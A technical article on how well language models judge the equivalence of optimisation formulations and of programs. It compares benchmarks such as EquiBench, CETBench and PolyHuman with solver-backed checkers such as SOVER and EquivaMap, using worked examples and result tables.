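GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro also did well with the full prompt, scoring 96.3 and 95.1 per cent. Neither produced a false equivalence, which is consistent with a prompt that tells the model to answer "no" when in doubt.

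### Taking the prompt apart

Robbins and colleagues ran two weaker versions of the prompt on the same pairs to find out which parts matter. One left out the definition, and the other, mentioned earlier, left the model to supply the usual unstated assumptions itself. The table gives the errors in 162 verdicts, with missed equivalences first and false equivalences second.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
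|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 8 and 0 |
| No definition | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 13 and 0 |
| Model supplies its own assumptions | 5 and 6 | 33 and 6 | 26 and 5 |

Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse, and Claude Opus 5 recognised two fewer equivalent pairs in each run. Both models can evidently apply a workable notion of reformulation without being given a definition. They were also still given the stated assumptions and the rule for converting the data, which determine much of what "equivalent" means for a particular pair.

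The assumptions mattered more. Without them, every language model wrongly judged some non-equivalent pairs equivalent for the first time, about two of the 12 in each run. Robbins and colleagues do not list these pairs, but the travelling-salesman constraints are likely candidates. A language model allowed to make reasonable assumptions could well assume at least four cities, which would make those constraints harmless. If so, its verdict was correct only for a slightly different question from the one asked.

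Missed equivalences also rose, most of all for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some formulations are equivalent only under an assumption. For example, the general workshop model is equivalent only when a bookshelf never earns more than a desk or demand exceeds the machine time. If the description omits the assumption and the language model doesn't add it, "not equivalent" is literally correct. This version of the prompt both left out assumptions and allowed the model to invent some, so the figures don't separate the harm done by each change.

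In 22 of its 486 runs across the three prompts, DeepSeek reached its output limit before giving a verdict. Robbins and colleagues counted each of these runs as "not a reformulation", so an unfinished answer was scored as a missed equivalence if the pair was equivalent and as a correct rejection if it was not.

They also tried the full prompt with reasoning switched off, using only the travelling-salesman pairs. There are eight of these, five equivalent and three not, and each model judged them three times.

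| Model, reasoning off | Equivalent pairs accepted (of 15) | Non-equivalent pairs rejected (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 9 |

GPT-4.1 judged every pair non-equivalent, so it was right on all the non-equivalent pairs. With reasoning on, the other six models also made no mistakes on these pairs, so reasoning removed the errors that the weaker ones made without it.

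With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 probably wrote its working into the answer, since it took longer than with reasoning on (22 seconds against 17) and cost more. The perfect scores at the top of the table therefore do not show that those models reached their verdicts without intermediate working.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of model could account for much of the gap between the two studies. With the same prompt and no reasoning, Claude Opus 5 accepted all 15 equivalent travelling-salesman cases and GPT-4.1 accepted none, a wider difference than any between the studies. If Bhattacharyya and Baranwal used small or older models as judges, their results are roughly as expected. Reasoning could also account for much of the gap, since it took DeepSeek V4 Pro from seven out of 15 to all 15, and judges that answer in a second or two cannot have reasoned much.

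The effect of the prompt is harder to assess. Claude Opus 5 does almost as well without a definition, but that doesn't show how a misleading definition would affect it. Gemini's definition left out most of the alterations it was then shown. Nobody has tested a stronger model with those instructions, and it might follow them even more closely.

The data differ as well. Some EquivaFormulation entries are untidy, such as one that gives a yes-or-no variable the type "continuous" and has "Binary" in the field for its dimensions. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal cleaned up such entries before testing. The answer keys also differ on whether rewriting variables as digits is valid, and Robbins and colleagues label it invalid. Leaving out those 234 pairs raises the earlier judges' scores only slightly, from 30 to 31 per cent for the bare judge and from 44 to 46 per cent for Gemini.

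Eighteen of Robbins and colleagues' 54 pairs come from EquivaFormulation, with nine alterations of each of two problems. They include two linear substitutions, a kind of alteration that one earlier judge recognised in 1 of 243 cases and the other in 6. Claude Opus 5 got all 18 pairs right in every run. So a model asked directly can judge these alterations correctly, although 18 pairs are too few to estimate an error rate.

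No published experiment fully separates these causes. The obvious way to do so would be to run each prompt on the same few models, with reasoning on and off, over all 2,178 pairs. At FLARE-NL's cost per pair with Claude Opus 5, one pass over the pairs would cost about $105. Until someone runs this experiment, Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's figures show how badly a direct judge can do, but they don't establish a limit on the method.

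### A prompt to start from

Suppose the workshop's manager has a trusted formulation A and a rewritten one, B, and expects prices to change, so B has to allow the same plans as A. A prompt could read:

```
Decide whether formulation B is equivalent to formulation A.

A plan is a number of desks and a number of bookshelves. Models A and B are equivalent if, for all permitted data, they allow exactly the same plans and rank any two allowed plans in the same order. B may rename, split or add variables, move the objective into a constraint, or change its units. These changes don't affect equivalence unless they break one of those two conditions.

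Model A has H hours, demand for D bookshelves, and a profit of c per desk and d per bookshelf. Model B uses the same H and D, but its profits are 100c and 100d. We assume only that H, D, c and d are positive.

Work through the comparison first. Then answer one of:
  EQUIVALENT, with a rule for reading a plan off B's variables
  NOT EQUIVALENT, with data and a plan, or two plans, to show it
  INCONCLUSIVE, with the step you could not settle
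```

The full text of both formulations goes below this, with every constraint explained in words as well as symbols.

Defining a plan in terms of desks and bookshelves matches the two models' variables by their meaning. This rules out turning surplus bookshelves into desks, which the more flexible relation in FLARE-NL would allow. Someone who needs only an optimal solution could use that relation instead. Zhu and Xu report on each relation separately, and a user who isn't sure which one matters can do the same by asking about conditions 1 and 2 in turn.

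The list of permitted changes is included because of the alterations that Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's judges missed. These changes don't count as differences in themselves, but the judge must still check that they were made correctly in B. The strict rule on assumptions comes from FLARE-NL, where the evidence for it was strongest.

Allowing the answer "inconclusive" departs from FLARE-NL, where doubt counts as "no". That default suits a user who wants to avoid false equivalences and doesn't mind rejecting some good rewrites. It also makes "no" ambiguous, because the judge may have found a fault or may only have been unable to decide. Neither study tested a third answer, so a user should check whether the model starts answering "inconclusive" in cases it could have decided.

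Asking for evidence makes a "no" much easier to use. If B has lost the limit on bookshelves, a good answer would give H = 100, D = 70 and a plan for 100 bookshelves and no desks, which the manager can check against both formulations in a minute. An answer that only says B has two extra variables should count as inconclusive. For a "yes", the manager can try the rule on a few plans, including some at the limits, and look for assumptions in the working that are not in the prompt.

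The model should have reasoning turned on and enough tokens to finish, and a reply that ends before the verdict is also inconclusive. Before relying on this method, it helps to run a quick trial with three altered copies of the trusted formulation: one with a variable split, one with slack variables added, and one with both changes and a different value for one limit. A judge that rejects the first two has the weakness that Bhattacharyya and Baranwal found. A judge that accepts the third has missed a small mistake hidden in a rewrite, which neither of their judges was tested on.

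## Asking a model directly about two programs

Researchers have tested direct judges on programs for longer than on optimisation models, and on many more pairs, so most of the published scores are for older models. The main test collections are EquiBench, CETBench and PolyHuman. The newest model their creators tested in full is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. The scores are a poor guide to how often a current model goes wrong, but they show which pairs are hard to judge.

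### Answers supplied by compilers

EquiBench, which Wei and colleagues published in 2025, has 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. Every pair needs a known correct answer, but nobody can run a program on every possible input, so Wei and colleagues got half of their answers from existing software that rewrites programs.

A compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, looks for dead code, meaning statements that cannot affect what the program does. Deleting a statement gives an equivalent program only if the statement is dead. A second compiler produced alternative versions of calculations for graphics chips, written in the CUDA language, by changing how the chip divides up and loads the data. The third tool was a superoptimiser, which searches for faster sequences of processor instructions. It can replace a loop that counts the 1s in a binary number with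 a single instruction. Wei and colleagues labelled its rewrites equivalent only if the superoptimiser could prove them correct.

The other 1,200 pairs are Python entries to programming contests. A pair counts as equivalent if the contest's judging system accepted both entries, and as non-equivalent if it accepted one and the other gave wrong answers. In some pairs a tool also renamed the variables.

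Wei and colleagues gave 19 models a definition of equivalence for the category, then the two programs, and asked them to answer only yes or no. For CUDA, for example, differences due to rounding did not count. For the contest programs, the prompt also included the problem statement. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The best model overall was o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Category | How the equivalent programs differ | o4-mini (%) | Average of 19 models (%) |
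|---|---|---|---|
| C | dead code removed | 76.2 | 49.0 |
| CUDA | data divided and loaded differently | 60.8 | 53.4 |
| Processor instructions | rewritten by a superoptimiser | 83.0 | 66.7 |
| Python | different algorithms | 89.0 | 68.6 |
| Python | renamed variables | 96.5 | 78.1 |
| Python | different algorithms and renamed variables | 88.5 | 68.5 |
| **All** | | **82.3** | **64.0** |

Changes to the prompt made little difference. Four worked examples raised GPT-4o's score from 65.0 to 66.5 per cent, and telling it to think step by step lowered the score to 62.5. The score of o1-mini changed by less than half a point under any of these prompts. Training seems to have mattered more, since the four best models (o4-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini) all reason without being told to.

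### Judging by resemblance

Wei and colleagues then measured how similar the two programs in each pair looked, using Moss, a tool that universities use to detect copied code. The models tended to answer "equivalent" when the programs looked alike and "not equivalent" when they didn't, so as similarity rose, accuracy improved on equivalent pairs and fell on non-equivalent ones.

A judge that relies on resemblance will reject equivalent programs that have been thoroughly rewritten. Of the 200 equivalent CUDA pairs, o3-mini recognised only 27.5 per cent and GPT-4o recognised none. Both models rejected at least 90 per cent of the non-equivalent pairs, but Wei and colleagues made those by pairing programs that perform different calculations, so a judge could reject them without reading closely.

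Such a judge can also accept a near-copy with a small fault. Wei and colleagues took a pair of equivalent CUDA programs that o3-mini had judged correctly. In the faster program, many threads (strands of work that run at the same time) copy numbers into shared memory and then use them. Two commands make every thread wait for the others, one before any thread reads the numbers and the other before any thread overwrites them. If either command is deleted, a fast thread can run ahead and make the result wrong. When Wei and colleagues deleted each command in turn, o3-mini judged both faulty versions equivalent to the original. After they told it that synchronisation commands were missing, it changed both verdicts and explained the fault correctly. Since it could explain the fault, its earlier errors evidently came from not checking that the commands were present.

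That is only one program, and a judge that reasons about what programs do but sometimes fails could produce much the same link between similarity and accuracy. Even for a careful human reader who ignores resemblance, a thorough rewrite is hard to verify and a small edit is easy to overlook.

### A pair that reads as equivalent

These two Python functions each take two lists of whole numbers and change the first number in `x`:

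```
def add_twice(x, y):
    x[0] = x[0] + y[0]
    x[0] = x[0] + y[0]

def add_double(x, y):
    x[0] = x[0] + 2 * y[0]
```

Adding a number twice is the same as adding its double, so the functions look equivalent. If `x` is `[10]` and `y` is `[3]`, both leave 16 in `x`.

But a caller can pass the same list twice. If `a` is `[10]`, the first line of `add_twice(a, a)` changes the number to 20. Because `x` and `y` both name the same list, `y[0]` is also 20, and the second line makes it 40. With `a` reset to `[10]`, `add_double(a, a)` gives 30.

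Programmers call this aliasing. A tester who creates two separate lists for every trial will never see the difference. A compiler has to rule out aliasing before it makes a rewrite like this one, and the same kind of analysis helped produce the dead-code labels in EquiBench. If the user states that `x` and `y` are always separate lists, the two functions are equivalent.

### Small edits with known effects

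Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2025), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, applied more than 20 kinds of edit to Python programs in a collection called SeqCoBench. They found that language models did barely better than scores that only measure matching text. CETBench, from *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2026), goes further by applying several edits in a row. It starts with contest programs and uses seven kinds of edit, each with a harmless and a harmful version. For example, renaming a variable everywhere is harmless, but missing one occurrence is harmful, as is replacing a loop that counts from 0 with one that counts from 1.

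Each pair received one to five edits. Oza and colleagues ran the edited programs on the contest's tests. They kept harmless edits only if the program still passed every test, and harmful ones only if it failed at least one. In the prompt, they defined equivalence as identical outputs for every input and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on edited pairs that were equivalent before editing.

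| Original pair | Edits | Correct verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical programs | harmless | equivalent | 97.0 | 98.5 | 90.5 |
| Identical programs | harmful | not equivalent | 81.0 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
| Two different correct solutions | harmless | equivalent | 71.8 | 70.7 | 54.8 |
| Two different correct solutions | harmful | not equivalent | 77.4 | 78.4 | 92.6 |

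It was mainly the older and smaller models that accepted faulty near-copies. Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion parameters, missed 139 of the 200 faulty copies, and DeepSeek-Coder, of similar size, missed all of them. GPT-4o missed 38 and GPT-5.1 missed 14.

GPT-5.1 had far more trouble recognising different solutions to the same problem. It rejected 45 per cent of these pairs after harmless edits, but it had already rejected 43 per cent of them before the edits, so the edits were not the main cause. The 92.6 per cent in the last row is also less impressive for this reason. GPT-5.1 had wrongly answered "not equivalent" for about half of those pairs before the harmful edits, and that answer became correct once the edits broke one of the programs.

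Oza and colleagues found such lucky answers when they read models' explanations. In many correct "no" answers, the model cited the difference between the two algorithms, which did not make the programs inequivalent, and missed the fault that did. Scoring only the verdict gives these answers full credit.

The paper's main finding is that simple edits significantly reduce performance. This is clearly true of the small models, but much less so of the newer ones. When equivalent and non-equivalent pairs count equally, GPT-5.1's score fell from 84.7 to 83.9 per cent after the edits, while GPT-4o's rose from 84.9 to 85.7. The 4,800 test pairs are also less varied than one might expect from their number, because they draw on solutions to only eight beginner-level problems.

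Asking for step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o worse at spotting faults. It caught 65.5 per cent of the faulty copies, down from 81.0, and its score in the last row of the table fell from 77.4 to 47.6. Oza and colleagues read 50 cases in which the step-by-step prompt had turned a right answer into a wrong one. In its explanations, GPT-4o often missed what a program-breaking edit had changed, and often treated a harmless edit as a fault. Describing all seven kinds of edit in the prompt, with examples, didn't help GPT-4o either. The hint that worked for o3-mini identified what was missing from one particular program, which a user who needs a verdict usually doesn't know.

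### Programs written by different people

Edited copies are convenient for testing, but a program migrated from Java to Python shares almost no text with the original. PolyHuman is an August 2026 collection of solutions that people wrote independently in C++, Java and Python. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) took two correct solutions and one incorrect one in each language for each of 500 contest problems, and combined them into 7,500 pairs. They prompted the models to reason about behaviour and not to rely on superficial similarity.

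They tested nine models, and o4-mini again did best. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for three of the models, as a range across languages or combinations of languages.

| Model | Equivalent, same language | Equivalent, different languages | Non-equivalent, same language | Non-equivalent, different languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80–84 | 81–85 | 83–93 | 87–93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59–66 | 62–64 | 91–94 | 86–92 |
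| Mistral-7B | 100 | 100 | 2–3 | 1–2 |

Mistral-7B classified almost every pair as equivalent. Its accuracy on the Python pairs from EquiBench was 51 per cent, about what either random guessing or always answering "equivalent" would produce on a balanced test. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish the two, so it helps to report accuracy separately for equivalent and inequivalent pairs.

o4-mini did no worse at comparing programs in different languages than programs in the same language, which is difficult to explain if it relies mainly on matching text. The older GPT-4o did worse across languages in CETBench, where it recognised about 66 per cent of equivalent pairs when one solution was in Java and the other in Python, compared with 73 per cent when both were in Python.

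Sun and colleagues also estimated how much similarity affects o4-mini's verdicts after controlling for other factors. They used about 3,000 same-language program pairs and measured similarity with CodeBLEU, which compares the text and structure of two programs. Each one-step increase on their similarity scale multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 1.24. Whether the programs were actually equivalent had a far larger effect, changing the odds by a factor of about 43. The verdicts therefore depended mostly on what the programs do, though similarity still influenced them.

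The difficulty of the problem affected accuracy more than the length of the code did. On the easiest problems, o4-mini answered "yes" to 83 per cent of equivalent pairs and 5.5 per cent of non-equivalent ones. On the hardest, the figures were 54 and 33 per cent. Because it made both kinds of error more often on the hardest problems, treating every doubtful case as a "no" would have fixed only some of the errors.

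To find out what was going wrong, Sun and colleagues asked o4-mini about 900 pairs three times each. The verdict changed between runs for 162 of them, or 18 per cent. In 81 cases at least two of the three verdicts disagreed with the label, and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected nine of these. The researchers then read through the other 72:

- In 38, the model understood the general approach but went wrong in working out what the code does. In one, both programs looked for the prime factors of a number. One divided out each factor as it found it and the other didn't, which changed the later steps, but o4-mini judged the programs equivalent.
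- In 17, it lacked a relevant fact. Java's `binarySearch`, for instance, finds a value in a sorted list, but if the value occurs several times it may return any of the positions. The model assumed it would return a particular one.
- In 17, the model's verdict was right or at least defensible, and the label was at fault. Four times there was a real counterexample that the contest's tests had missed. The other 13 pairs came from problems that allow several correct answers, so two accepted programs can print different things.

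EquiBench and CETBench also rely on contest tests for some of their labels and could contain the same kind of mistake. But the 17 cases don't give an error rate for PolyHuman as a whole, because Sun and colleagues checked only the cases where the model disagreed with the label.

Sun and colleagues also gave the 72 difficult pairs to two newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the label on 36 and Gemini 3 Flash on 31, and neither agreed with it on 24. On some of those 24, all three models may have been right and the label wrong. They chose these pairs because o4-mini had failed on them, so the results are weak evidence of how often the newer models fail in general. But different models fail on different pairs, which makes a second opinion from another company's model worth having.

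Scores also depend on seemingly minor details. Wei and colleagues reported that o4-mini scored 96.5 per cent on EquiBench pairs with renamed variables and 89.0 per cent on pairs with different algorithms. Sun and colleagues ran it on the same pairs with their own prompt and got 91 and 82 per cent. A gap of a few points between two models in different papers may therefore not reflect a difference between the models.

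### Signs that a verdict rests on appearance

A user who does not know the right answer can still look for this weakness by changing the question in ways that have a known effect on the answer.

| Change | What should happen to the verdict |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of the two programs | nothing |
| Rename the variables consistently in one program | nothing |
| Ask again in a new conversation | nothing |
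| Compare one program with a copy of itself that contains a deliberate fault | it should be "not equivalent" |

Equivalence is symmetric, so if a model's verdict changes when the two programs are swapped, at least one of its comparisons was unsound. Renaming shouldn't change the verdict either, provided that the new names don't clash with others and nothing outside the program depends on the old ones. Renamed variables were already the easiest category for o4-mini in 2025, so a current model that gets them wrong deserves little trust on anything harder.

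A stable verdict can still be wrong. When Oza and colleagues asked three small models each question five times, the models gave the same answer every time to most questions, and taking the majority answer brought no significant improvement. The fourth change in the table is a harder test, especially if the fault is subtle. A wrong starting value in a loop or a missing wait command is a better test than a missed variable name, which usually crashes the program and is easy to spot. When Oza and colleagues left renaming out of the edits, GPT-4o caught only 75.5 per cent of the faulty copies.

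A model's explanation can also show that it has not compared the programs closely. Statements such as "both programs sort the list and take the largest gap" describe the programs' apparent purpose and would be equally true of a faulty copy. A useful explanation traces specific values, including boundary cases, through both programs and includes any assumptions about the input. For `add_twice` and `add_double`, it should include the condition that `x` and `y` must be different lists. A "not equivalent" verdict needs a counterexample, as it does for optimisation models.

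## Having a model propose a correspondence that a solver checks

A direct judge comparing two optimisation models works out, in one reading, which variables in one model correspond to which in the other and whether the objective and every constraint fit that correspondence. The first task takes some understanding of what the variables mean, while the second is mostly algebra. Several tools therefore have a language model propose the correspondence and a solver test it.

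The solver needs a proposed correspondence because it can only compare formulas about the same variables. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (Astorga, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an SMT solver in a simpler setting. A language model writes many candidates for each part of an optimisation model. Candidate objectives and constraints share one list of variables, so the solver can remove duplicates such as 2x + 3y and 3y + 2x. When the candidates are different lists of variables, the solver can't compare them, and the language model identifies duplicates instead.

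### Two plants, written two ways

A company must make exactly 10 units at two plants. The first plant makes a units at $3 each and has room for 6. The second makes b units at $5 each and has room for 8:

```
minimise    3a + 5b
subject to  a + b = 10
            0 ≤ a ≤ 6,  0 ≤ b ≤ 8
```

A rewrite uses the total output, s, and the first plant's lead over the second, r:

```
minimise    4s − r
subject to  s = 10
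            0 ≤ s + r ≤ 12,  0 ≤ s − r ≤ 16
```

The correspondence is s = a + b and r = a − b, so a = (s + r)/2 and b = (s − r)/2. Substituting these turns 3a + 5b into 4s − r, a ≤ 6 into s + r ≤ 12, and b ≤ 8 into s − r ≤ 16. In the original, the best plan makes 6 units at the cheap plant, which is its limit, and the other 4 at the second plant, for $18 + $20 = $38. In the rewrite, s is fixed at 10, so the cost is 40 − r, which is lowest when r is as large as possible. The limit s + r ≤ 12 means r can be at most 2, so the lowest cost is again $38.

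Now suppose the rewrite omits the limit s + r ≤ 12. It then allows s = 10 and r = 10, for a cost of only $30. Converted back, this plan has the first plant making 10 units, but it has room for only 6. Anyone can check this counterexample in a few seconds, but finding it required the right correspondence.

The example adds numbers to one from Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, who leave the costs, capacities and demand as letters. Their printed original has a + b ≤ d, but the problem in words asks for exactly d units. The same kind of check would catch this error, because producing zero units satisfies the printed original but not the rewrite.

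### Checking one solution

EquivaMap, a tool by Zhai and colleagues (2025), tests a correspondence on a single solution. It solves the rewrite for one set of data, converts the optimal solution into values for the original's variables, and checks that those values are feasible in the original and reach its optimal value. In the two-plant example, the rewrite's solution s = 10, r = 2 becomes 6 and 4 units, which is feasible and has the optimal cost of $38, so the pair passes. If the rewrite omits the limit s + r ≤ 12, its solution becomes 10 and 0 units, and the pair fails.

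This improves on comparing optimal values alone. A rewrite that measures cost in cents has a different optimal value, but EquivaMap evaluates the converted plan with the original's objective, so the units make no difference.

One solution is still weak evidence of equivalence. Suppose the rewrite keeps the first plant's limit but omits the second's, s − r ≤ 16. Its best plan is still 6 and 4 units, so EquivaMap accepts it, although the rewrite now also allows all 10 units to come from the second plant. Accepting it is correct under the one-way relation that Zhai and colleagues chose and with these costs, but would be incorrect if the second plant became the cheaper one.

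A wrong correspondence can also pass by luck. In the workshop with bookshelves at $30, the best plan has no bookshelves, so a correspondence that multiplied the number of bookshelves by seven would pass. Zhai and colleagues give the language model three attempts at a correspondence and accept the pair if any attempt passes. Extra attempts can't hurt if the check never passes a wrong correspondence, but when it tests only one solution, each attempt is also another chance for a wrong one to pass.

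### Checking every solution

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's tool, SOVER, replaces the single solution with a search for counterexamples among all of them. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-5.4-mini proposes a correspondence for the variables and another for the data, and a follow-up prompt has it correct them.
2. A program uses the correspondences to write both models in the same variables.
3. Z3, an SMT solver, searches for a point that is feasible in only one of the two models.
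4. If there is none, Z3 searches for two feasible points that the models rank differently.

For the two plants, step 2 replaces s with a + b and r with a − b. If the rewrite is complete, step 3 finds no counterexample. If s − r ≤ 16 is missing, Z3 can return a = 0 and b = 10, the plan that EquivaMap did not check.

Step 4 catches mistakes in the objective. If someone wrote 4s + r instead of 4s − r, step 3 would find no error because the constraints are unchanged. But under the original objective, a plan of 6 and 4 units costs $38 and a plan of 2 and 8 units costs $46, while under the faulty one they cost $42 and $34. The ranking is reversed, so this pair of plans is a counterexample. An objective of 400s − 100r would pass, because it multiplies every cost by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

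If both searches end in "unsatisfiable", the two models have the same feasible set and the same ordering, so their optimal solutions match. Z3's result covers every feasible plan, including plans with fractions of a unit.

Slack variables have no counterpart in the original. If a rewrite of the workshop has x + y + t = 100 with t ≥ 0, SOVER therefore counts a plan of desks and bookshelves as feasible when some value of t satisfies the constraints. The guarantee also requires the correspondence to be reversible. Suppose the rewrite contained a third, very cheap plant, and the correspondence set its output to zero. A search over a and b alone would never reach a plan that uses the third plant, so it would miss the difference.

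### How a solver can show that no counterexample exists

A search that finds nothing normally proves nothing. For linear constraints there is a short certificate that settles the matter. Suppose a rewrite of the workshop adds the constraint x + 2y ≤ 170, and the user wants to know whether it excludes any plan that the original allows. Adding two of the original's constraints gives the answer:

```
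x +  y ≤ 100
     y ≤  70
-------------
x + 2y ≤ 170
```

Every plan that meets the first two constraints also meets the third, so adding the third excludes no plans. The certificate consists of the numbers 1 and 1, called Farkas multipliers. The checker multiplies the first two constraints by these numbers and adds the results. It accepts the certificate if the left sides add up to exactly the left side of the third constraint and the right sides add up to no more than its limit.

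Multipliers for inequalities can't be negative, because multiplying by a negative number turns "at most" into "at least", but an equation can take any multiplier. In the two-plant model, subtracting a + b = 10 from a ≤ 6 leaves −b ≤ −4, so the second plant must make at least 4 units.

If the new limit were 160, no multipliers would work, and 30 desks and 70 bookshelves would be a counterexample, since 30 + 140 = 170. By Farkas's lemma, linear constraints always have either multipliers that work or a counterexample, as long as fractions are allowed and at least one point satisfies the original constraints. When variables must be whole numbers, there may be neither. For example, if 2x ≤ 5 and x is a whole number, then x is at most 2, but halving the constraint proves only that x ≤ 2.5. A checker then needs other evidence, such as a complete list of the possibilities.

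Zhu and Xu use Farkas multipliers to confirm that two feasible sets are equal. Their program finds correspondences by simple rules, such as matching variables by name. It stores every number as an exact fraction to avoid rounding errors, and separate code rechecks each piece of evidence before the program reports a conclusion. All 731 pieces of evidence from their three test runs passed this check. SOVER instead relies on Z3's own result, so its users have to trust Z3.

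### Nonlinear models and tolerances

Some correspondences are nonlinear. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal describe two cylindrical water tanks, 3 and 4 metres high, that together must hold at least 100 cubic metres. In the original model, the variables are the volumes V₁ and V₂, which can be at most 60 and 80 cubic metres and cost 10 and 14 per cubic metre. In the rewrite, the variables are the radii r₁ and r₂, so the correspondence is V₁ = 3πr₁² and V₂ = 4πr₂². The cheapest plan has volumes of 60 and 40 cubic metres, or radii of about 2.52 and 1.78 metres, and costs 1,160.

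No solver can exactly settle every question about models that contain functions such as logarithms and sines. For these models, SOVER uses dReal, a solver that works to a tolerance. An "unsatisfiable" result from dReal is exact. Its other result means only that a slightly loosened version of the formula may have a solution, which can happen near a boundary even when the original formula has none. For example, no volume is both at most 60 and more than 60, but 60 meets both conditions if they are loosened by 0.00001.

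SOVER therefore looks only for differences larger than 0.001, and treats dReal's inexact result as a possible counterexample or as inconclusive. As a result, it can guarantee only that an optimal solution of either model maps to a solution of the other whose value is within 0.001 of the best.

SOVER also checks that the correspondence reaches every solution of the original. Suppose the rewrite required the first tank's radius to be at least 2 metres. Every pair of radii would still give legitimate volumes, and the best plan would still be allowed. But the first tank would have to hold at least 37.7 cubic metres, so the plan with 20 in the first tank and 80 in the second would have no counterpart. To find such a gap, SOVER looks for a solution of the original that no solution of the rewrite comes close to.

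### SOVER's results

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal tested SOVER on the 2,178 pairs on which their direct judges did poorly, and it got 2,173 right. They also reran EquivaMap on those pairs, using its published code and several newer language models, and it got 1,935 right.

| Alteration | Equivalent? | Pairs | SOVER | EquivaMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables and data | yes | 243 | 243 | 234 |
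| Rescale the objective | yes | 243 | 242 | 166 |
| Move the objective into a constraint | yes | 243 | 243 | 233 |
| Add slack variables | yes | 243 | 241 | 234 |
| Replace variables with digits | yes | 234 | 234 | 207 |
| Substitute variables linearly | yes | 243 | 243 | 186 |
| Swap in an unrelated model | no | 243 | 243 | 241 |
| Swap in an unrelated model with nothing to optimise | no | 243 | 243 | 237 |
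| Drop a constraint that does not affect the optimum | no | 243 | 241 | 197 |
| **All** | | **2,178** | **2,173** | **1,935** |

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal attribute EquivaMap's errors mainly to bad correspondences. That fits its poor result on rescaled objectives, which the check itself handles well. Its result on the last alteration is harder to explain. EquivaMap rejected 197 of the 243 pairs, but its test should pass nearly all of them if the dropped constraint doesn't affect the optimum. Either many of the dropped constraints did affect the optimum, or EquivaMap often rejected pairs for the wrong reason.

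SOVER's two errors on dropped constraints are also odd, since a sound check should never accept a non-equivalent pair. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal don't explain them. The program may misread the models, or the labels may be wrong. Dropping a constraint that follows from the others, like x + 2y ≤ 170 in the workshop, leaves an equivalent model.

The comparison with the direct judges slightly favours SOVER. Its follow-up prompt gives two of the test's alterations, splitting a variable in two and replacing it with digits, as examples of correspondences. It also explains what to do when a description calls a variable "100 times larger", and a companion prompt for the data says that the right multiplier is almost always 1. Gemini, as a direct judge, was given a definition that didn't mention most of the alterations. Some of the gap between 44 per cent and 99.8 per cent of the equivalent pairs must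 come from these hints. But they can't explain how SOVER avoids false equivalences, because Z3 still has to verify whatever the language model proposes.

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal also wrote 150 nonlinear pairs, 100 equivalent and 50 with a subtle fault, such as a tightened constraint, a wrong coefficient or a reversed inequality. SOVER got 149 right. The language model found the correspondence for 99 of the 100 equivalent pairs, and SOVER certified those 99. SOVER also rejected all 50 faulty pairs, including one for which the language model had proposed a wrong correspondence. A direct judge's result would be most interesting on these pairs, but nobody has published one.

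They then tested SOVER on a July 2026 version of FormulationBench, the collection that Robbins and colleagues built, and it was right in 111 of 116 tests. This score can't be compared directly with that of Claude Opus 5, which made no errors on a different set of 54 pairs. The breakdown lists 20 tests for the first formulation of each of the 20 problems, and some of these may compare a formulation with itself.

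SOVER takes 7.07 seconds per pair on average. Checking with Z3 takes 0.03 seconds of that, and the language model's proposals take nearly all the rest.

### When a solver-backed check loses to a reader

Robbins and colleagues tested EquivaMap and a plain comparison of optimal values on the same 54 pairs they gave their direct judge. They rebuilt EquivaMap to handle lists and tables of variables, and used Claude Opus 5 to propose the correspondences. Comparing optimal values got 83.3 per cent of the pairs right and EquivaMap got 81.5 per cent, whereas Claude Opus 5 got every pair right as a direct judge.

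Five kinds of pair account for every error that the two solver-backed methods made:

| Kind of pair | Equivalent? | Pairs | Optimal value | EquivaMap | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables replaced by digits | no | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Extra constraint that excludes valid solutions | no | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Different model, same optimal value | no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rescaled objective | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
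| Nonlinear correspondence | yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All others | | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **54** | **45** | **44** | **54** |

All five of EquivaMap's false equivalences come from the first two rows, where the rewrite works on the test instance but not on every instance. The three extra constraints are the travelling-salesman ones that fail only with two or three cities, so a solver run on a larger instance cannot detect the fault, while a reader can still consider the small cases. The solver's arithmetic was correct, but it checked equivalence only on the test instance, and Robbins and colleagues had asked about every instance.

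Both digit rewrites count as errors only because Robbins and colleagues changed their label. Under Zhai and colleagues' original label, EquivaMap would score 85 per cent, still well below the direct judge's score.

EquivaMap accepts only linear correspondences, so its language model, Claude Opus 5, could not express the right one for any of the five nonlinear pairs. The same model recognised all five as equivalent when it could answer freely. Optimal-value comparison got these pairs right only because it doesn't need a correspondence.

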